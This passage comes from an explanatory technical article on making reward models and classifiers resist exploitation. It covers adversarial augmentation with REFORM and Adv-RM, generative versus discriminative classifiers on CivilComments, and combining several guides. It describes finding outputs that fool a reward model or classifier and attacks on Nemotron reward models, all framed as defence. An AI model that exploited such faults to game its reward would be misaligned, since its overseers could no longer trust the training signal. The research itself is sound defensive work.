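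1. Select the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. Earlier research suggests that these influence it most.
2. Generate bad variants with high rewards and good variants with low rewards.
3. Keep a bad variant if it scores above the pair's preferred response, and a good variant if it scores below the rejected one.
4. Add these variants to the training data with the correct labels, and train a new reward model from scratch.

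A similar procedure could work for a sentiment classifier. A developer could fine-tune a language model on restaurant complaints and steer it towards a positive score. Most of the output would still be complaints, so those with high scores could reveal cues that fool the classifier, such as "anniversary". The developer could then add these complaints to the classifier's training data with negative labels.

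Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two safety datasets, which it enlarged by about 10%. They then altered test responses by adding padding, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting them in capitals. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, although capitals were a partial exception. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

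They also used the new reward model for best-of-16 and for two ways of fine-tuning a language model. The output was about as readable as before, and Gemini, another language model, rated it slightly less harmful. Best-of-16 is limited to 16 draws, and the reinforcement learning was stopped early, so these tests show that REFORM didn't make the output worse under moderate optimization. They don't provide a figure comparable to Adv-RM's two to three times as many useful steps.

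The two searches probably find different faults. REFORM chooses only among words to which the language model assigns high probability, so it tends to produce readable text. Adv-RM has no such restriction, and some of the faults it found involved gibberish. REFORM also scores unfinished responses with a reward model trained on complete ones, so it may miss some failures.

### Classifiers that have to explain every word

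Adding examples fixes only the faults that someone has found. A generative classifier might avoid some faults from the start. Once a cue correctly sorts most of the training texts, a discriminative classifier's loss on those texts is close to zero, so it has little left to learn from them, but a generative classifier still has to predict every word.

Li and colleagues tested this idea on five datasets, of which only CivilComments contains text. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of comments the classifier handles worst, such as toxic comments that mention a particular identity. The generative classifier reached 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for an ordinary discriminative one, but its overall accuracy was only 79.8%, against 90.6%. A discriminative classifier trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 58.1%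 in the worst group, and its overall accuracy was still 90.1%.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon reached the opposite conclusion in *Generative vs Discriminative?* (2026). They object that earlier evidence came mostly from images and often compared networks that differed in more than the training objective. For their controlled experiment, they created artificial data. Each example has one number that really depends on the label, another that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and several that are pure noise. They trained a discriminative network with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440 on the same data.

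The discriminative network relied mainly on the number that depends on the label. The generative network relied on the misleading number and failed when the researchers removed that number's link to the label. As they added more noise, the generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's fell only a little. More training data didn't solve the problem, and a pair of small transformers gave similar results.

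Having to model every word can make a classifier less accurate because, as in naive Bayes, each word contributes to the odds. A word like "anniversary" that is three times as likely under the positive label adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the log odds of that label. Irrelevant words should add zero, but the estimates are never perfect. If 100 irrelevant words have independent errors of about 0.1 each, their total error is typically about 1.0, almost as much as "anniversary" adds.

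However, the experiment may have put the generative networks at a disadvantage. Within each class, the misleading number forms two clusters, one for the 90% of examples where it agrees with the label and one for the other 10%. The generative networks model each number with a single bell curve, which can't represent two clusters. The correct odds from this number never exceed 9 to 1, but a single bell curve can give odds of about 85 to 1 if the clusters are narrow. A language model doesn't have this limitation because it predicts a separate probability for every token.

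The experiments on text therefore matter, although they compare BERT with GPT-2, which differ in design as well as objective. In one experiment, Kasa and colleagues rewrote film reviews so that most positive ones were in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. When 90% of the reviews followed this pattern, both classifiers were about 90% accurate overall, but in the worst group BERT's accuracy was about 27% and the generative GPT-2's was close to zero.

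They also used CivilComments. The table gives worst-group accuracy for models of different sizes.

| Classifier | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Standard pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| Generative GPT-2 | 0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2 with the label at the end | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

In the compromise in the last row, the model learns to predict the whole text followed by its label, but predicts only the label when it classifies a new text. It still has to learn about every word, but errors in predicting those words don't directly affect the score. This worked best at two of the four sizes.

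The two studies thus disagree about the same dataset, which may be partly because they chose the final version of each model differently. Li and colleagues gave toxic and harmless comments equal weight, while Kasa and colleagues used a measure that favours the more common class, harmless comments. If the worst group consists of toxic comments, a classifier that flags more comments will do better in that group and worse overall. The generative results fit this explanation. Li and colleagues report 61% in the worst group and 80% overall, while the largest model that Kasa and colleagues trained from scratch scored 37% and 90%. The cutoff between toxic and harmless hardly matters for steering, which uses the classifier's score and not its label.

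Neither study used its classifiers for steering. Some generative classifiers have been used that way, including GeDi, whose output was the least grammatical in Kumar and colleagues' comparison. This may be due to GeDi's steering strength rather than its design, but it still shows that a generative guide doesn't guarantee readable text.

### Combining several guides

A developer can also steer with several unchanged classifiers at once, which helps when they make different mistakes. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, best-of-16 chose texts with an average quality of 1.25. If two classifiers share half the variance of their errors, choosing by their average score raises this to 1.33. Adding more classifiers of the same kind can't raise it above 1.44, because the shared errors remain.

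Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one of the Nemotron reward models didn't work on the other, which suggests that guiding classifiers can have quite different faults. In their experiments, training on the attacks worked at least as well as averaging several reward models.

Instead of averaging the classifiers' scores, MuCoLa can require a text to pass a separate threshold for each classifier. If one classifier gives the anniversary complaint 0.75 and another gives it 0.10, a threshold of 0.5 for both rejects it. In an average, a very high score from one classifier could outweigh a low score from the other. When Kumar and colleagues combined a classifier trained on film reviews with one trained on Yelp reviews, MuCoLa's sentiment accuracy was 7 to 9 points higher than with the better single guide. This tested the combination under steering, but the two evaluators used to measure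 accuracy were trained on data from the same sources as the guides, so the figures may overstate the gain.

In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) flatten the reward model for an image generator without retraining it. They replace an image's reward with the lowest reward among slightly altered versions of the image. Other measures of quality got worse when they optimized for the original reward, but improved when they optimized for the flattened one.
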